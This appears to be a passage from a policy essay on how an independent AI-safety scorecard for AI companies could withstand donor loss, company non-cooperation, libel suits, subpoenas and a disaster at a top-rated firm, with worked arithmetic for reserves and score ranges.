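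Raters could insure themselves against lawsuits with less money if they pooled their reserves. Suppose five raters each have a 5 per cent chance a year of a suit that costs $2 million. Separately, they would need $2 million each, or $10 million in total, to be sure of covering a suit against any of them. A shared fund of $4 million would cover two suits in the same year, and the chance of three or more is only about 1 in 860. That calculation assumes that the suits are unrelated, but a single developer might go after several raters together, as OpenAI did with its critics. The shared fund should therefore hold more than $4 million, though it would still be cheaper than five separate ones.

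The last part is a plan in case the rater stops working. A university or another nonprofit should agree in advance to take over if no new edition appears for 18 months. It would hold up-to-date copies of the evidence, the scores and the code that combines them, with permission to use them and enough money to produce one edition. Until the successor takes over, the website should mark the old scores as expired. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend withdrawing audit findings automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold.

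### Five tests

Losing one donor is the easiest test of the design. With a 10 per cent limit, one departure would cost the scorecard at most $300,000 a year. Savings of $1.5 million, half a year's running costs, would cover that gap for five years. Donors may leave together, though, because many have similar views and investments. If three left at once, the savings would last about 20 months, probably long enough to find replacements or publish a smaller edition. The design survives this unless donors in general lose interest in AI safety.

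If the top-rated company stops cooperating, the scorecard can carry on, but its grades become less informative. The rater should then publish a range. Suppose the company averages 3.0 on FLI's scale for the 80 per cent of the weight where there is evidence, and the rest is unknown. If everything unknown were an F, its score would be

0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.40,

and if everything unknown were an A+, it would be

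0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 4.3 = 3.26.

The published result would be 2.40 to 3.26, or a C+ to a B. The rater would neither guess in the company's favour nor assume the worst, which are the two bad choices Buck Shlegeris described. It would also avoid inventing a score, which got Leapfrog into trouble. A company with good practices could narrow the range by describing them. But ranges overlap, so the rater might no longer be able to say who came first, and journalists would like the index less. If the other leading companies copied the refusal, the ranges could become too wide to be useful, and only compulsory disclosure would fix that.

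A rater should be able to handle a libel suit over a grade in most American courts. It would have published its weights and evidence and kept a record of asking the company to check the facts, so actual malice would be very hard to prove. The insurance and the reserve should cover an early dismissal, but they might not cover a full trial like Leapfrog's, where the hospitals want more than ten times the reserve in legal fees. An unusual suit could therefore still bankrupt the rater, especially if the insurer refused to pay or the company sued in a court with weak protection for libel defendants.

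A subpoena would damage this rater much less than it did Encode or the Midas Project, because the rater would already have published its funders' names, its evidence and its reviewers' coded scores. Only the reviewers' identities behind the codes and any confidential conversations with company employees would still be secret. The rater should keep as few notes of those conversations as it can, but it must not destroy any once it expects a lawsuit. With a lawyer to object in time, it should survive a subpoena. A government investigation lasting years would be harder to survive, because the reserve is meant for short disputes and officials could frighten the donors.

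The scorecard might not survive a disaster at a company it had rated highly. In principle, one disaster shouldn't end its credibility. Suppose the top company's chance of a disaster is 1 in 500 a year if the grades are informative, and 1 in 100 if they are worthless and all companies are equally risky. A reader who was 80 per cent sure that the grades were informative should afterwards be

(0.8 × 0.002) ÷ (0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 44 per cent

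sure. This is a big fall, but the reader would still have some reason to consult the grades. The public would probably be much less forgiving, and the companies with low grades would make the most of it. Unlike Moody's and S&P after 2008, an AI scorecard has no captive readers.

The rater can prepare by promising that outsiders with access to all the rater's files will investigate any disaster at a company holding one of its top two grades. If they find that nobody outside the company could have seen the danger, the rater might recover. If they find that the reviewers missed warning signs in the rater's own evidence, the successor should take over with new reviewers and different weights.
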